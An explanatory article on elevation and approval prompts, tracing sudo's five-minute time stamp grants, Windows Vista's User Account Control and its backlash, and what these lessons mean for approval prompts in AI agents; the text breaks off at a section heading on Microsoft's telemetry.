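# Windows User Account Control, sudo and approval prompts for AI agents

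## What an elevation prompt is for

An elevation prompt asks a person to approve a program's request for administrator rights, which allow it to change the machine for everyone who uses it. On Unix and Linux, the best-known version is sudo, which typically asks for a password before running a command as root, the account with unlimited rights. On Windows, it is the User Account Control (UAC) dialog, which Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista. According to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, the rationale for both is that people should use administrator rights temporarily, for the task that needs them. AI agents that run commands and edit files for a person now show similar approval prompts, and their designers face problems that the designers of sudo and UAC faced first.

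### Programs borrow the rights of the person who runs them

Operating systems generally decide what a program may do based on the account it runs under. In Windows, every process (a running program) carries an access token that lists the user's rights. According to Microsoft's *How User Account Control works*, Windows creates the token when the user signs in and starts the desktop with it, and programs the user then opens inherit it from the desktop. Nobody chooses rights for each program separately, so a card game can ordinarily open the same tax returns and family photographs as the person playing it, though it needs neither.

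When a person works as administrator, the programs they start inherit control of the whole machine. According to Microsoft's *Understanding and Configuring User Account Control in Windows Vista*, the Windows XP setup program made every account it created an administrator by default, and any program an administrator launched could write to system files and change settings for all users. Browsing the web or reading email on such an account was risky because a hostile attachment could gain access to the operating system as well as the user's documents. Chen, Dunagan and colleagues (2005) reported in *A Black-Box Tracing Technique to Identify Causes of Least-Privilege Incompatibilities* that most Windows users ran as administrator all the time, largely because so much Windows software expected it. The security engineer Johansson, in *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control*, put the share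 at over 90 percent.

Saltzer and Schroeder had set down the remedy long before, in their 1975 tutorial paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Their principle of least privilege holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that having fewer privileged programs reduces both the chances to misuse privileges and the number of programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. They meant their design principles as warnings that any design that breaks one deserves a careful second look.

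The rights a person needs change with the task. Someone who writes letters all morning needs no administrator rights, then needs them for two minutes after lunch to install a program. A standard user, meaning an account or process without administrator rights, cannot complete the installation, but an account with those rights exposes the machine all morning. Elevation solves this by giving a program administrator rights (root rights on Unix) that it did not start with. An elevation prompt is the dialog or password request through which a person can allow this. Microsoft's guide to Vista used "elevate" for the request, but requesting rights and granting them are different things, because Windows can elevate a program without a prompt and a person can approve a forged prompt that elevates nothing.

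Windows has two elevation prompts. A standard user sees a credential prompt, which requires an administrator's name and password. An administrator, whose programs also run with standard rights until elevated, sees a consent prompt and by default only has to choose Yes or No. Approving either prompt gives the rights to a whole program, and the processes it starts usually inherit them. Approving an installer therefore allows much more than the one change the person had in mind.

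### A printer driver

To use the printer down the hall, an office worker's computer needs a driver, the software that turns a document into instructions for that model of printer. Windows can fetch one from the office's print server through a feature named Point and Print. Until August 2021, a standard user could do this by default. After PrintNightmare, a group of vulnerabilities in Windows printing, Microsoft concluded in *Point and Print Default Behavior Change* (2021) that the old default did not protect customers well enough, and it limited driver installation to administrators.

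When the worker picks the printer, Windows now prompts for an administrator's name and password before installing the driver, according to Microsoft's *Manage new Point and Print default driver installation behavior*. If the worker has neither, a technician has to enter them. Windows installs the driver with administrator rights, while the worker's browser and word processor keep their standard rights. Offices that find this too slow can include the drivers in the system image they install on every computer, or temporarily turn off the restriction. Microsoft warns that no combination of other measures is equivalent to leaving the restriction on.

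Microsoft has also dropped some requirements for administrator rights. Mark Russinovich, in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control*, recalls that Windows XP required them even to look at the time zone in the clock's control panel. Changing the time zone affects only how the computer displays the time, and Vista removed the requirement. Whether a task needs a prompt is therefore partly a design decision, and a vendor can remove some prompts without weakening security.

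### Informing, proving presence, authorizing

A prompt can do three jobs. It can inform a person that something is about to happen, prove that a person is there rather than a program sending fake clicks, and authorize an action that goes ahead only if the person approves it.

The UAC prompt gives the user little information. It shows the program's name and, if the file has a verifiable digital signature, the publisher's name, but not what the program will do with the elevated rights. The background is gray for Windows' own tools and programs from verified publishers, and yellow for programs that are unsigned or that Windows does not trust. Russinovich points out that for unsigned software the dialog gives little more than a file name, which malware can copy. The dialog also does not list the code libraries the program will load.

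Presence is easier to establish. *Web Authentication*, the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for signing in to websites with security keys and passkeys, distinguishes presence from verification and consent. A "test of user presence" is typically a touch on the device, with a true-or-false result. It shows that somebody is there, but not who. "User verification", by PIN or fingerprint for instance, is meant to distinguish one user from another. "User consent" is more demanding, since it includes "reading and understanding prompts". The standard treats a physical gesture as a common way to indicate consent, but a computer can record only the gesture. Whether the user understood the prompt is a guess, as it is with every approval button.

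The Windows consent prompt works much like a check that someone is at the computer. By default it appears on the secure desktop, a separate screen that only Windows processes can reach, so an ordinary program cannot click Yes for the user. Anyone at an unlocked computer can still click it, even a child. The credential prompt is stricter because it requires an administrator's password.

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines authenticating as verifying who is making a request, and authorizing as granting access. It also defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which creates "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access". An elevation prompt fits that description well, though nothing in the mechanism makes the person use that judgment.

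A prompt can do one of these jobs and fail at another. Someone who clicks Yes without reading has proved their presence and authorized the program, but has learned nothing. Malware can also draw an imitation of the secure desktop, which a user may believe. If it copies a consent prompt, the user is misinformed, but Microsoft notes that clicking Yes gives the malware no rights, because the prompt did not come from Windows. A credential prompt proves more about the person than a consent prompt does, but a fake one may let malware collect an administrator's password. Typing the password into the fake does not elevate anything either, and Microsoft says that other protections limit what malware can do with it.

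### Malware and mistakes

How much this matters depends on whether the danger is malware already running under the user's account or the user's own mistake, such as approving the wrong installer or changing a system setting without understanding what it does.

Malware running under a user's account already has that user's rights, which are enough for much of what it is designed to do. Russinovich notes that, as a standard user, it can start itself at every logon, steal or delete all of the user's data, and join a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). None of this triggers an elevation prompt. Johansson made the same point about personal data, which the user's programs can access whether or not they run as administrator. The gap was still there many years after Vista. When Google (2024) added a layer of encryption to its Chrome browser, it explained that the Windows service it had relied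 on protects stored passwords and cookies from other users of the computer, but not from malicious programs running as the logged-in user. Malware known as infostealers exploits this gap.

Standard rights do keep a program away from the antivirus and firewall configuration, a company's central policies and other people's accounts on a shared computer. To reach those, malware has to get past the prompt, and the attacker can choose the moment and the disguise. Johansson expected attackers with no better idea to simply ask the user for permission, and he expected many users to give it if the program promised something fun. Malware can run and draw on the screen without administrator rights, so Microsoft's reassurance that a forged prompt can appear only if the user has already installed malware, and that programs needing administrator rights cannot install themselves silently, is weaker than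 it sounds.

A prompt meant to catch mistakes has to interrupt at the right moment and give the person a reason to stop. It does not have to resist forgery, because nobody is trying to get a mistake past it. Saltzer and Schroeder strictly distinguished preventing mistakes from stopping attacks. They observed that systems with no real protection often contain features against mistakes, perhaps good enough that any breach is probably deliberate, but they still refused to call such systems secure. By the same reasoning, a prompt that any competent attacker can get around may still save a careless user from a harmful mistake, so evidence that it fails against malware does not settle whether it is worth having.

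Johansson argued for asking people because no program can discern the intent of another. A filter cannot tell whether a website collects a credit card number to ship a book or to pass it to criminals, but the user may know, given proper information. However, a user who sees just a file name and two buttons often has little more to go on than the computer does.

### Security boundaries

A prompt can stop some attacks without its maker promising to fix every way around it. A separation that carries such a promise is called a security boundary. Microsoft's servicing criteria for Windows define a boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust, and list the separation between users as one. If someone finds a way across a boundary and the flaw is severe enough, Microsoft intends to issue a security update or guidance.

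The criteria, last revised in May 2026, leave UAC off that list and class it as a defense-in-depth feature, which adds some protection without a guarantee. A bypass, meaning a way for a program to gain administrator rights without the prompt that should have appeared, gets no security update by default, although Microsoft may address it in a later version of Windows. Microsoft reasons that a bypass poses no direct risk by itself, because the attacker must first get onto the machine by some other means. That is sound, but it is little help to a user whose machine already has malware on it, which is when a prompt against malware would have to work.

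### Habituation

Even a prompt that no program can forge or avoid depends on the attention of the person who answers it. Habituation is the decline in attention to a warning as it is repeated. Russinovich wrote that the vast majority of users do not read the elevation dialog. Johansson wrote that users had learned to dismiss dialogs, and he blamed the number of dialogs, their useless wording and the instructions in product manuals to click yes. Both are judgments by experienced practitioners, not measurements, and neither separates people who ignore a dialog because they have seen it many times from people who ignore it because it never contained anything they could act on.

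Printing is one example of how repeated prompts arise. After the 2021 change, some users saw a prompt to trust the printer and enter administrator credentials every time they tried to print. Microsoft called this unexpected and traced one form of it to mismatched driver files. The server held a newer version than the package it handed out, so Windows detected a difference at every print job and prompted again. No attack was involved, but staff who see such prompts for a month learn that they mean nothing, and a real attack would later produce a prompt that looked much the same.

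Habituation harms the three jobs unequally. A user who clicks without reading still proves that somebody is there and still authorizes the action, but is no longer informed, so the authorization loses most of its value. Prompts also compete for the user's attention, so adding one to catch a rare mistake can make a prompt that might have caught malware less effective. Johansson said the hope behind UAC was that prompts would become rarer as developers fixed their programs, and that users would consider the remaining ones more carefully, though he noted that this was the theory.

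### When an agent asks

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its own steps toward a goal a person has set, and carries them out by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Unless someone restricts it, an agent on a personal computer has the rights of the account that started it, like any other program. Its makers can require a person's approval in several ways. Per-action approval means asking before each sensitive action. A session grant is one approval that covers further actions for a limited time or within one session, as when sudo doesn't ask for the password again for a few minutes. A standing permission holds until someone revokes it. Broader approvals mean fewer interruptions, but more actions that nobody has reviewed. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a check on every access and advised skepticism toward any scheme that saves time by remembering the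 result of an earlier check, since the authority behind it may have changed. They were concerned with machine time, but remembering the answer to a prompt saves a person's time, which makes it much more tempting. Sudo and UAC have asked people for approval for decades. What did that achieve, and does it work when an agent does the asking?

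## sudo and its five-minute grant

sudo is about a quarter of a century older than UAC. By default, each password a user types buys a session grant of five minutes. How much such a grant should cover has been harder to settle than how long it should last, and sudo's developers have changed their answer several times.

### From su to sudo

Bob Coggeshall and Cliff Spencer wrote the first version of sudo around 1980 at the State University of New York at Buffalo, according to the Sudo project's history. An older edition of that history gives the date only as "the early 1980's", so the year is approximate.

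Administrators at the time used su, which switches a terminal to another account until the user switches back. Coggeshall, who looked after the university's Unix machines, explained in Hackaday's *Interview inventing the unix sudo command* (2014) that it was too easy to forget that a terminal was still working as root and to damage the system by accident. He and Spencer combined two existing system calls, one that changes the account a process runs under and one that starts a program. Their tool ran one command as root and left the shell, the program that reads what the user types, with its ordinary rights. The original release had 153 lines of code.

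On this account, sudo began as a protection against mistakes. Having to type "sudo" before a command reminds the user that it will run as root. The reminder works with or without a password, so skipping the password for five minutes barely weakens it. The password matters more when somebody else is at the keyboard or a program the user doesn't control calls sudo.

su also had a problem with passwords. It asks for the password of the account it switches to, so everyone who administers a machine that way has to know root's. Several of Hackaday's readers thought this was the better reason for using sudo, which asks for the user's own password. One pointed out that removing a colleague from sudo's policy file is far easier than changing the root password and notifying 30 people. Another noted that su leaves only a login in the log, while sudo logs the commands. A third saw a cost, which is that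 the personal password of anyone who may use sudo now protects root too, and needs the same care.

An updated version of sudo appeared on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, in December 1985. Someone in the thread objected that it was redundant because su could already run a single command as root. It could, but only with the root password. Todd C. Miller made his first public release of sudo in 1994 and still maintains it. Quest Software paid for part of his work from 2010 until February 2024.

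### One command, step by step

Suppose a technician logs in to a Linux print server and uses sudo to restart the printing service. sudo first checks its policy, normally the file /etc/sudoers, in which each rule sets who may run which commands, on which machines and as which account. A sample rule in ManKier's *sudoers*, a copy of the policy's manual, lets every member of the group "wheel" run any command on any machine as any user. When several rules match, the last one applies, even if an earlier one is more specific. sudo has to look up the rule before it asks for a password, because the rule may waive it. If the technician isn't in the policy, sudo refuses the command and by default sends mail to root.

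sudo then looks for a time stamp record, the evidence that the technician entered a password recently. If it finds no valid record, it asks for the technician's own password. The technician gets three tries, and an unanswered request expires after five minutes. The first time someone uses sudo, it also prints a short lecture. Once the password is right, sudo writes a new record.

Before running the command, sudo discards most of the technician's environment variables, the settings that a program inherits from whatever started it. Passing them on could let an ordinary user change how a program running as root behaves. sudo logs both successful and failed attempts by default. Since version 1.9 it can also send the log to another machine, which makes it harder for someone who has become root on the print server to erase the record.

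If the technician runs a second command two minutes later, sudo finds the record and doesn't prompt for the password. It still checks the policy and writes to the log.

The sudo prompt gives less information than the UAC dialog. By default it consists of sudo's name, the words "password for" and the user's name. Administrators can add the name of the machine or of the account that the command will run as, but *sudo(8)*, sudo's manual page, lists no placeholder for the command to be run. That hardly matters when the technician has just typed the command on the line above. But if a long installation script calls sudo halfway through, the same prompt appears and the technician has to guess what it is for.

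The password is also weaker proof than it seems that a person is present. sudo has an option to read it from another program's output instead of the terminal, so a script that has stored the password can supply it with nobody at the keyboard. sudo is better at authorization, because even a user who enters the right password can't run a command that the policy forbids.

### What a record contains

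sudo keeps the records in one file per user, in a directory that only root may write to. Miller's *sudoers_timestamp(5)* (2023), the manual page on their format, lists the fields. A default record holds:

- the user ID of the account whose password sudo checked
- the device number of the terminal, meaning the window or remote login in which the user was typing
- the ID of the terminal session
- the start time of the session's first process, usually the shell
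- the time at which the user last ran a command through sudo

A later command runs without a password only if it matches the first four and the last is recent enough.

Sudo originally kept one empty file per user and used the file's modification time as the time stamp. Typing a password in one window therefore let the user run sudo in all their other windows without retyping it, including in remote logins. Version 1.4.0 added support for a separate time stamp for each terminal, and separate records later became the default.

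Recording the terminal number was not enough, because a user could log out and a new session could start on a terminal with the same number before the old time stamp expired. From version 1.8.6p7, sudo also recorded the session ID, but systems eventually reuse session IDs too. When a user on the project's mailing list asked what could still go wrong, Miller answered in *Comparing -k and -K* that somebody who logged in as the same user on the same terminal, with the same session ID, could use the old credentials. Getting that ID would probably mean starting enough processes for the system's numbering to wrap around, which he had never tried but thought should be possible. Since version 1.8.22, sudo has also stored the start time, which prevents reuse after logout in most cases, although some systems give programs no easy way to find out when a process started.

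The time stamp file needs protection too, since anyone who could write a record in it could approve their own commands. sudo ignores the directory that holds the file if root does not own it or if another user can write to it. Older versions kept the files in /tmp, the shared directory for temporary files, where users on some systems could create their own time stamps. sudo also ignores time stamp files from before the machine last started, if it can determine when that was.

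When users chain commands so that the output of one becomes the input of the next, several commands may call sudo at the same moment. Purely for convenience, sudo locks the record until the user answers the first request, so the others wait and then use the same answer.

### The clock restarts at every use

The five minutes run from the last sudo command, because sudo updates the time in the record whenever the user runs something through it. Suppose a user runs sudo commands from the same terminal at minutes 0, 3, 7, 14 and 30. After the user types the password at minute 0, the grant lasts until minute 5. The command at minute 3 extends it to minute 8, and the command at minute 7 extends it to minute 12. The grant has expired by minute 14, so sudo prompts for the password again, and it does the same at minute 30.

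| Timeout | sudo asks at minute | Prompts | Grant open (minutes) | Total open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 3, 7, 14, 30 | 5 | never | 0 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 0, 14, 30 | 3 | 0–12, 14–19, 30–35 | 22 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 0, 30 | 2 | 0–29, 30–45 | 44 minutes |

Raising the timeout from zero to five minutes saves this user two prompts and leaves the grant open for a total of 22 minutes. Raising it from five to 15 minutes saves only one more prompt and adds another 22 minutes, so the second increase is a worse trade-off. These numbers depend on the pattern of work. Someone who runs one command a day gets one prompt whatever the timeout, so a longer timeout only adds open time.

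Much of the open time comes from sudo restarting the timeout with each command. If the timeout ran from when the password was entered instead, the 15-minute setting would still produce two prompts, but the grant would be open for 30 minutes rather than 44. At five minutes the choice is less obvious, because a fixed limit would reduce the open time by only two minutes and add a fourth prompt.

Each use of sudo restarts the five-minute clock, so a grant has no maximum length, and a busy administrator may rarely let it expire. A user who runs something through sudo every four minutes can type the password in the morning and not see the prompt again until the evening. A script can also keep the grant open by calling sudo -v every few minutes, which extends the grant without running anything else.

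The default also varies. Ubuntu's *sudoers_timestamp* lists 15 minutes for its build of sudo, and Debian's build uses the same value. Delinea sells a comparable command named dzdo, and its *dzdo.timestamp_timeout* lists a default of zero, which means asking every time. These differences seem to reflect different judgments about how much interruption users will accept. Probably no one could have measured a single right value for both a home laptop and a bank's servers.

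### Shorter, longer and permanent grants

Administrators can set the timeout to any number of minutes, including fractions. Setting it to zero gives per-action approval, at least for each command started through sudo. With a negative number, the record lasts until the machine restarts, though by default it applies only to the terminal session in which the user typed the password.

They can also choose what a record has to match:

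- A "global" record covers all of the user's login sessions, as the original design did.
- A "tty" record, the default, covers one terminal.
- A "ppid" record covers commands with the same parent process, usually one shell.
- A "kernel" record, which only OpenBSD supports, keeps the time stamp in the operating system's core as part of the terminal device. It allows no negative timeouts and at most 60 minutes.

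Users can end a grant early with sudo -k, which cancels it for the current session, or sudo -K, which removes all of their records. Neither needs a password, which makes sense because both only take rights away. The developers added -k so that people could cancel their grant automatically when logging out. When -k is put before a command, sudo ignores any existing record, asks for the password and leaves the record unchanged. With -N, sudo accepts a valid record but doesn't restart the clock. Users can therefore apply a stricter rule to individual commands than the administrator has set.

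An administrator can attach the NOPASSWD tag to a rule in the policy file, and sudo then runs the listed commands without asking for a password. sudo -k has no effect on this standing permission because there is no record to cancel. In one of ManKier's examples, a user named ray may stop processes, list files and remove print jobs as root on one machine without a password. In another, any user may mount and unmount a CD-ROM on three machines. A third lets full-time administrators run every command on every machine without a password.

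These rules carry very different risks. The CD-ROM rule names two exact commands, so whoever misuses it can do little except mount or unmount a disc. The rule for full-time administrators makes anything that runs under their accounts as powerful as root, the same problem that least privilege was meant to end on Windows XP. Policy rules can have start and end dates, so a contractor's permission, for example, can expire automatically.

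NOPASSWD suits unattended work such as overnight backup scripts, when nobody is there to type a password. The administrator decides whether to allow a command when writing the rule, instead of each time the command runs. That may be a better time to decide, because the administrator isn't trying to finish a task, but the rule has to be right for every later use.

### What one password covers

When a technician enters a password to restart the printing service with sudo, the same password also covers deleting user accounts or replacing system files for the next five minutes, if the policy allows the technician to do so. Sudo's record of the authentication does not include the command that prompted it. AI agents that offer to "allow for this session" similarly let one approval cover later actions, though which actions it covers differs from agent to agent.

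By default, sudo checks that a request comes from the same terminal and session, but not whether a person typed it. If the technician downloads a script and runs it in the same window three minutes after entering the password, the script can call sudo and get root rights without a prompt. With "ppid" records, sudo would require the password again, because the script is a different parent process from the shell.

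The five-minute grant is harder for unrelated malware in the background to use. If a program has no terminal, sudo compares parent processes, so a program that started from the desktop doesn't match a record from the technician's terminal window. But malware that can edit the user's files may be able to change the shell's startup settings so that its commands run inside the terminal the next time the user opens one. It can then wait there for the user to type the password.

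The timeout also has no effect on programs that are already running. sudo can start a shell as root, and that shell keeps its rights until someone closes it. The user then has what Coggeshall wanted to avoid, a terminal in which every command runs as root. One Hackaday reader complained that many online tutorials tell people to do roughly this, by using sudo to start su. In Windows, elevated rights belong to a process's access token and end with it, whereas a sudo record outlives the command that created it.

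Restricting the policy to a few commands gives limited protection, because many programs can start other programs or open any file. Another of those readers gave the example of a colleague who is allowed to edit one network settings file as root. Once the editor is running as root, she can use its ordinary file-opening feature to open the file that lists the system's accounts and change her own user ID to root's. Rules with wildcards can also be too broad. ManKier gives the example of a rule that lets operators display any file whose name starts with "/var/log/messages". Because the wildcard also matches spaces, an operator can add a second file name to the command and read /etc/shadow, where Linux systems keep password hashes.

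Listing forbidden commands works even less well. A user who may run everything except a shell can copy the shell under another name and run the copy. The manual calls such restrictions "advisory at best".

sudo has several partial answers to this. It can prevent a program from starting others, or check each new command against the policy and log it. The second method, which it calls intercept mode, doesn't work with every program, and it can't restrict which files a root shell reads or writes. By default, the intercepted commands also don't need a fresh password when the grant has expired.

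The neatest solution for people who need to change a protected file is sudoedit. It makes a temporary copy that belongs to the user, opens it in an editor with the user's ordinary rights, and copies the result back if the user has changed anything. The editor never has root rights, so its other features are harmless. sudoedit elevates only the two copying steps, which is much closer to what the user wanted than running an entire editor as root. If the user can write to the directory that contains the file, they could replace the file with a link to a different one, so current versions refuse by default to edit files in such directories.

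### When old approvals came back to life

sudo needs to measure the five minutes with a clock that the user can't change. Some desktop systems let ordinary users set the time, and setting it back would have kept a grant open for longer. sudo now uses a clock that only moves forward, where the system provides one.

Before that, a more surprising flaw had gone unnoticed for years. Sudo's *Authentication bypass when clock is reset* traces it to the lecture that new users see. sudo printed the lecture whenever a user had no time stamp file. The command sudo -k, which cancels a grant, used to delete that file, so people who ran it got the lecture again. In version 1.6 the developers changed -k to keep the file and set its time to the epoch, the moment in 1970 from which Unix systems count time. A time stamp that old should have expired, but if the computer's clock also stood at 1970, the cancelled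 grant looked new and sudo ran commands without a password. A user could set the clock back, and on some machines a drained battery also reset it.

The flaw, CVE-2013-1775, affected versions up to 1.8.6p6. It worked only if the user had successfully run sudo before, and it did not let anyone run commands that the policy ruled out. The likely attacker was a person at somebody else's unlocked computer, who could cancel the grant and then restore it without knowing the password. sudo did not log the cancellation. A fix in February 2013 made sudo ignore any time stamp file set to the epoch.

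Vendors disagreed about how serious this was. In Red Hat's bug tracker, Danen (2013), in *CVE-2013-1775 sudo*, recorded a low severity, while Canonical's *CVE-2013-1775* (2013) gave it high priority for Ubuntu. The advisory suggests that the ratings differed because sudo was the main way to run commands as root on Ubuntu and Mac OS X, so the person at the computer was more likely to have used it before.

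A newer flaw affected sudo-rs, a rewrite of sudo in the programming language Rust. Some administrators configure sudo to ask for the password of root, or of the account the command will run as, instead of the user's own. sudo-rs added these options in version 0.2.5. According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-64517* (2025), versions before 0.2.10 checked the target account's password but then wrongly recorded the ID of the user who had typed the command.

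As a result, one account's password could stand in for another's. Suppose the policy lets a user run commands as the database account or as root, and requires the password of whichever account they choose. A user who knew only the database password could enter it, then run a command as root from the same terminal before the record expired, without being asked for root's password. Debian's *CVE-2025-64517* describes the person who could exploit this as already "highly-privileged", since the policy had to allow them to run commands as other users. Ubuntu lists the severity as 4.4 out of 10, or medium.

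Rust prevents many memory errors, but this was a mistake about what the record should mean, which no programming language would have prevented. The original sudo had addressed the same problem long before. Since version 1.6.3p2, if an administrator chose to require the target user's password, sudo had included that user's name in the time stamp file's name. Its current records have a separate field for the account whose password sudo checked.

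## Windows Vista's prompts and the backlash, 2006 to 2008

Sudo users ask for root rights themselves by typing one extra word before a command. In Windows Vista, a program usually makes the request, and the user learns of it when the prompt appears. Many Windows programs of the time requested administrator rights they didn't need, so people saw prompts for tasks that looked harmless. Some at Microsoft presented the prompts as a defense against malware, others as a way to make developers change their software.

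### Why programs expected administrator rights

Windows had offered accounts without administrator rights since Windows NT 3.1, but few people used them. Johansson used one on Windows XP and found that doing so could be extremely painful.

Some of the obstacles to using a standard account were small. In *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control*, Russinovich gives the example of the XP clock, which would not let a standard user even view the time zone. XP used one privilege for changing both the time zone and the system time, and some sign-in protocols depend on the system time. Companies that had moved their staff to standard accounts still kept traveling employees as administrators, only so that their calendars would show appointments at the right hour. Vista gave the time zone its own privilege and granted it to everyone.

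Other programs needed administrator rights because of where they kept their data. Many saved settings in the Program Files folder or in the system-wide part of the registry, the database where Windows and its programs store configuration. Each user has a private folder and a private part of the registry for these settings. Developers rarely noticed the mistake, because nearly every customer was an administrator and the program worked. Microsoft's *The Windows Vista and Windows Server 2008 Developer Story* (2006) adds that some applications checked for an administrator's token before they would run, even though nothing they did required one.

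Users therefore stayed administrators because their programs required it, and developers could keep writing such programs because users were administrators. Vista did not end this quickly. Fathi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of developing the core of Windows, wrote in *User Account Control* that in the first half of 2008, 75 percent of machines had a single account with full administrator privileges, excluding machines in companies and in families that used parental controls.

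### From double click to elevated program

In Vista, the first account on a machine became a protected administrator, an administrator account whose programs run with standard rights until elevated. When this user signs in, Windows creates two access tokens, one with full administrator rights and one with standard rights, and starts the desktop with the standard one.

The standard token keeps only five privileges, such as shutting down the computer and changing the time zone. It still lists the Administrators group, but Windows may use that entry only to refuse access. Without the entry, the standard token could open a file that the full token could not, if the file's permissions barred administrators but admitted another group that the user belonged to.

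Suppose a protected administrator double-clicks the installer of a photo editor. Windows first has to work out whether the installer wants administrator rights. A program written for Vista declares this in its manifest, a description inside the program file, by choosing one of three settings:

- "asInvoker" means that it runs with the rights of whatever started it.
- "highestAvailable" means that it wants the most rights this particular user can get.
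- "requireAdministrator" means that it cannot work without administrator rights.

Older installers have no such declaration, so Windows guesses by looking for words such as "setup", "install" or "update" in the file name, and for byte sequences that common installation tools leave in the programs they produce. It also checks a database of older programs with known needs.

The security researcher Joanna Rutkowska objected that Vista made users choose between running an installer as administrator and not running it at all. Her example, in a ZDNet report that Brown (2007), in *Mac vs. PC*, copied to a Linux mailing list, was downloading a free Tetris game. Running its installer as administrator gave it access to every file and the whole registry. Vista had no prompt that let a game install itself and do nothing else.

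If the installer needs elevation, the normal attempt to start it fails with an error code reserved for this case. The desktop then passes the request to a Windows service, which checks it again, checks any company policy, and starts a small program named Consent. Consent takes a picture of the screen, dims it, switches to the secure desktop, and shows the picture behind the dialog, so the user seems to be looking at the same desktop, dimmed.

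The stripe across Vista's dialog was blue for a component of Windows, gray for software signed by another publisher, and orange for unsigned software. The consent prompt had Continue and Cancel buttons. Microsoft's engineers called elevation through the credential prompt "over the shoulder" because another person usually came over to type the administrator's password.

If the user refuses, the program that made the request receives an "access denied" error. If the user agrees, the service starts the installer with the full token, while the desktop and everything else keep the standard one. A standard user's elevated program runs under the administrator's account, with that account's files and settings, while a protected administrator's runs under the same account as the user's other programs.

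Many people asked why they had to confirm something they had just double-clicked. Steve Hiskey, the lead program manager for UAC, answered in June 2006. Windows lets programs send keystrokes on a user's behalf, as speech-input software does for people who can't type, so malware could start an administrative program in the same way. Hiskey wrote in *Reducing Elevation Prompts in RC1* that Windows could not distinguish a program started by the user from one started by malware.

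One of his readers suggested that Windows skip the prompt if the chain of events leading to it had begun at the physical keyboard or mouse. That would have removed many prompts, but Windows would have had to trust everything between the click and the launch. The desktop runs with standard rights, so any other program with standard rights can send it keystrokes. Speech input would also have looked like an attack, because it doesn't begin at the keyboard or mouse.

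### Helping old programs and shielding elevated ones

Vista ran most old programs with standard rights and used file and registry virtualization to keep many of them working. If an old program tried to create a settings file in the Windows folder without the necessary rights, Vista created the file in the user's private folder and used that copy when the program read the file later. Vista treated the system-wide part of the registry similarly. It did not virtualize executable files, because users could have ended up with private copies that an administrator's updates would miss. Microsoft told developers not to rely on virtualization in later versions of Windows.

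For programs that needed more help, Microsoft wrote "shims", small compatibility fixes that Windows applies to particular programs. One kind reports the user as a member of the Administrators group to programs that would otherwise refuse to run.

Integrity levels protect elevated programs from the others. Windows assigns every process one of four main levels. Most programs run at medium, elevated programs at high, and Windows' own services at system. The low level was for programs at particular risk, especially Internet Explorer in its new Protected Mode. A process cannot change anything at a higher level, even if its account has permission to do so. It also cannot read a higher-level process's memory or send fake clicks and keystrokes to its windows. Windows needed this check because a protected administrator's elevated and ordinary programs belong to the same account, and the older permission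 system let programs running under the same account tamper with each other.

### Prompts in the test versions

Testers saw far more prompts than Microsoft had planned. Hiskey admitted that there were "a LOT" of them in the February 2006 test release and still too many in Beta 2. He expected people to see many prompts while setting up a new machine and few after the first days. But some programs, including a web-camera application and the updater for Microsoft's own Messenger, prompted every time the user signed in. One tester couldn't delete an icon from his own desktop without elevating. Another wrote that he turned UAC off because Visual Basic 6, an old Microsoft programming tool, had needed elevation so often.

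Much of the early criticism was about the number of prompts rather than the principle behind them. The security writer Bruce Schneier titled a post on a test version of Vista *Microsoft Vista's Endless Security Warnings*, but in the essay he quoted there, Paul Thurrott welcomed the model and said that Windows should have had it years earlier.

Before release, Hiskey's team reviewed each prompt in Windows to see whether a standard user could safely do the task without it. Standard users could now install all critical updates at once without elevation, but they still needed it to choose among updates or remove one. This distinction was sensible because malware that triggered the new function could only make the machine safer. When a user joined a network, Windows now chose the "public" setting by default, which needed no elevation. Task Manager, which lists running programs, opened with standard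 rights and prompted only if the user asked to see other users' programs. Microsoft also applied compatibility shims to the web-camera program and the Messenger updater.

Like sudoedit on Unix, these changes separated a narrow, harmless operation from a broad right, so nobody had to approve the broad right just to allow the operation.

Testers asked for a simpler fix, letting users mark parts of Windows for elevation without a prompt, but Hiskey refused. If a user marked the Microsoft Management Console, a general tool for administering Windows, malware could start it with instructions to create a new administrator account. He thought this would lead to worms, malware that spreads by itself.

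He wanted users to learn a simple rule instead. They should approve a prompt that followed from something they had just done, and cancel one that appeared unexpectedly, such as while they were reading email. The rule requires no technical knowledge, but it helps only if unexpected prompts are nearly always bad. Users who see a prompt at every sign-in learn to approve unexpected ones, so the rule depended on cutting the number of prompts. It also doesn't protect against malware that waits until the user installs something.

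### Cancel or allow

Apple's advertisement "Security" first aired on US television on February 5, 2007, according to MacRumors' *New 'Security' Get-a-Mac Ad Targets Vista* (2007). It was part of the "Get a Mac" campaign, in which two actors played a PC and a Mac. Adweek's *Get a Mac* describes a tall bodyguard who stood beside PC and made him cancel or allow everything that either character said. When PC tried to explain why he needed the guard, the guard replied, "You are pointing out Vista's flaws. Cancel or allow", as quoted in The Mac Observer's *New Apple Ad Takes a Harder Swing at Vista*.

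The joke exaggerated, since UAC interrupted only requests for administrator rights, not ordinary communication. In *The UAC is Your (Mostly Silent) Friend*, Petzold (2007), a programmer and writer who had installed Vista on three machines, called the advertisement shamelessly dishonest. He reported that UAC was busy during setup but virtually silent in daily use, even while he developed software. He was responding to a friend, Jeff Prosise, who had complained of "constant badgering" while setting up a new Vista machine. The two reports don't conflict, since Petzold also found UAC busy during setup. Reviewers and new owners tend to judge a system in its first weeks, when they are installing their software, and Johansson thought much of the advice to disable UAC came from that period.

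The prompts were also hard to understand, which a setup phase doesn't explain. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, blogging at Columbia University as smb (2007), described asking Windows to delete a program and getting a permission prompt that did not make clear which program it was about, or whether Windows would remove the program or only change it. He accepted that dangerous operations need explicit permission, and thought some of the difficulty was inherent in the problem rather than a result of Vista's need to support older software.

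Fathi later published a sample of what users had told Microsoft. One disliked being asked "if I want to do what I just told the computer to do". Another felt that Vista wanted approval for "every little thing that I do on my PC". A third found the constant requests annoying but liked that children now had to ask for a password before changing things. The prompt let that parent control what someone else did, while the other two users were only confirming their own decisions.

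### What Microsoft's telemetry recorded

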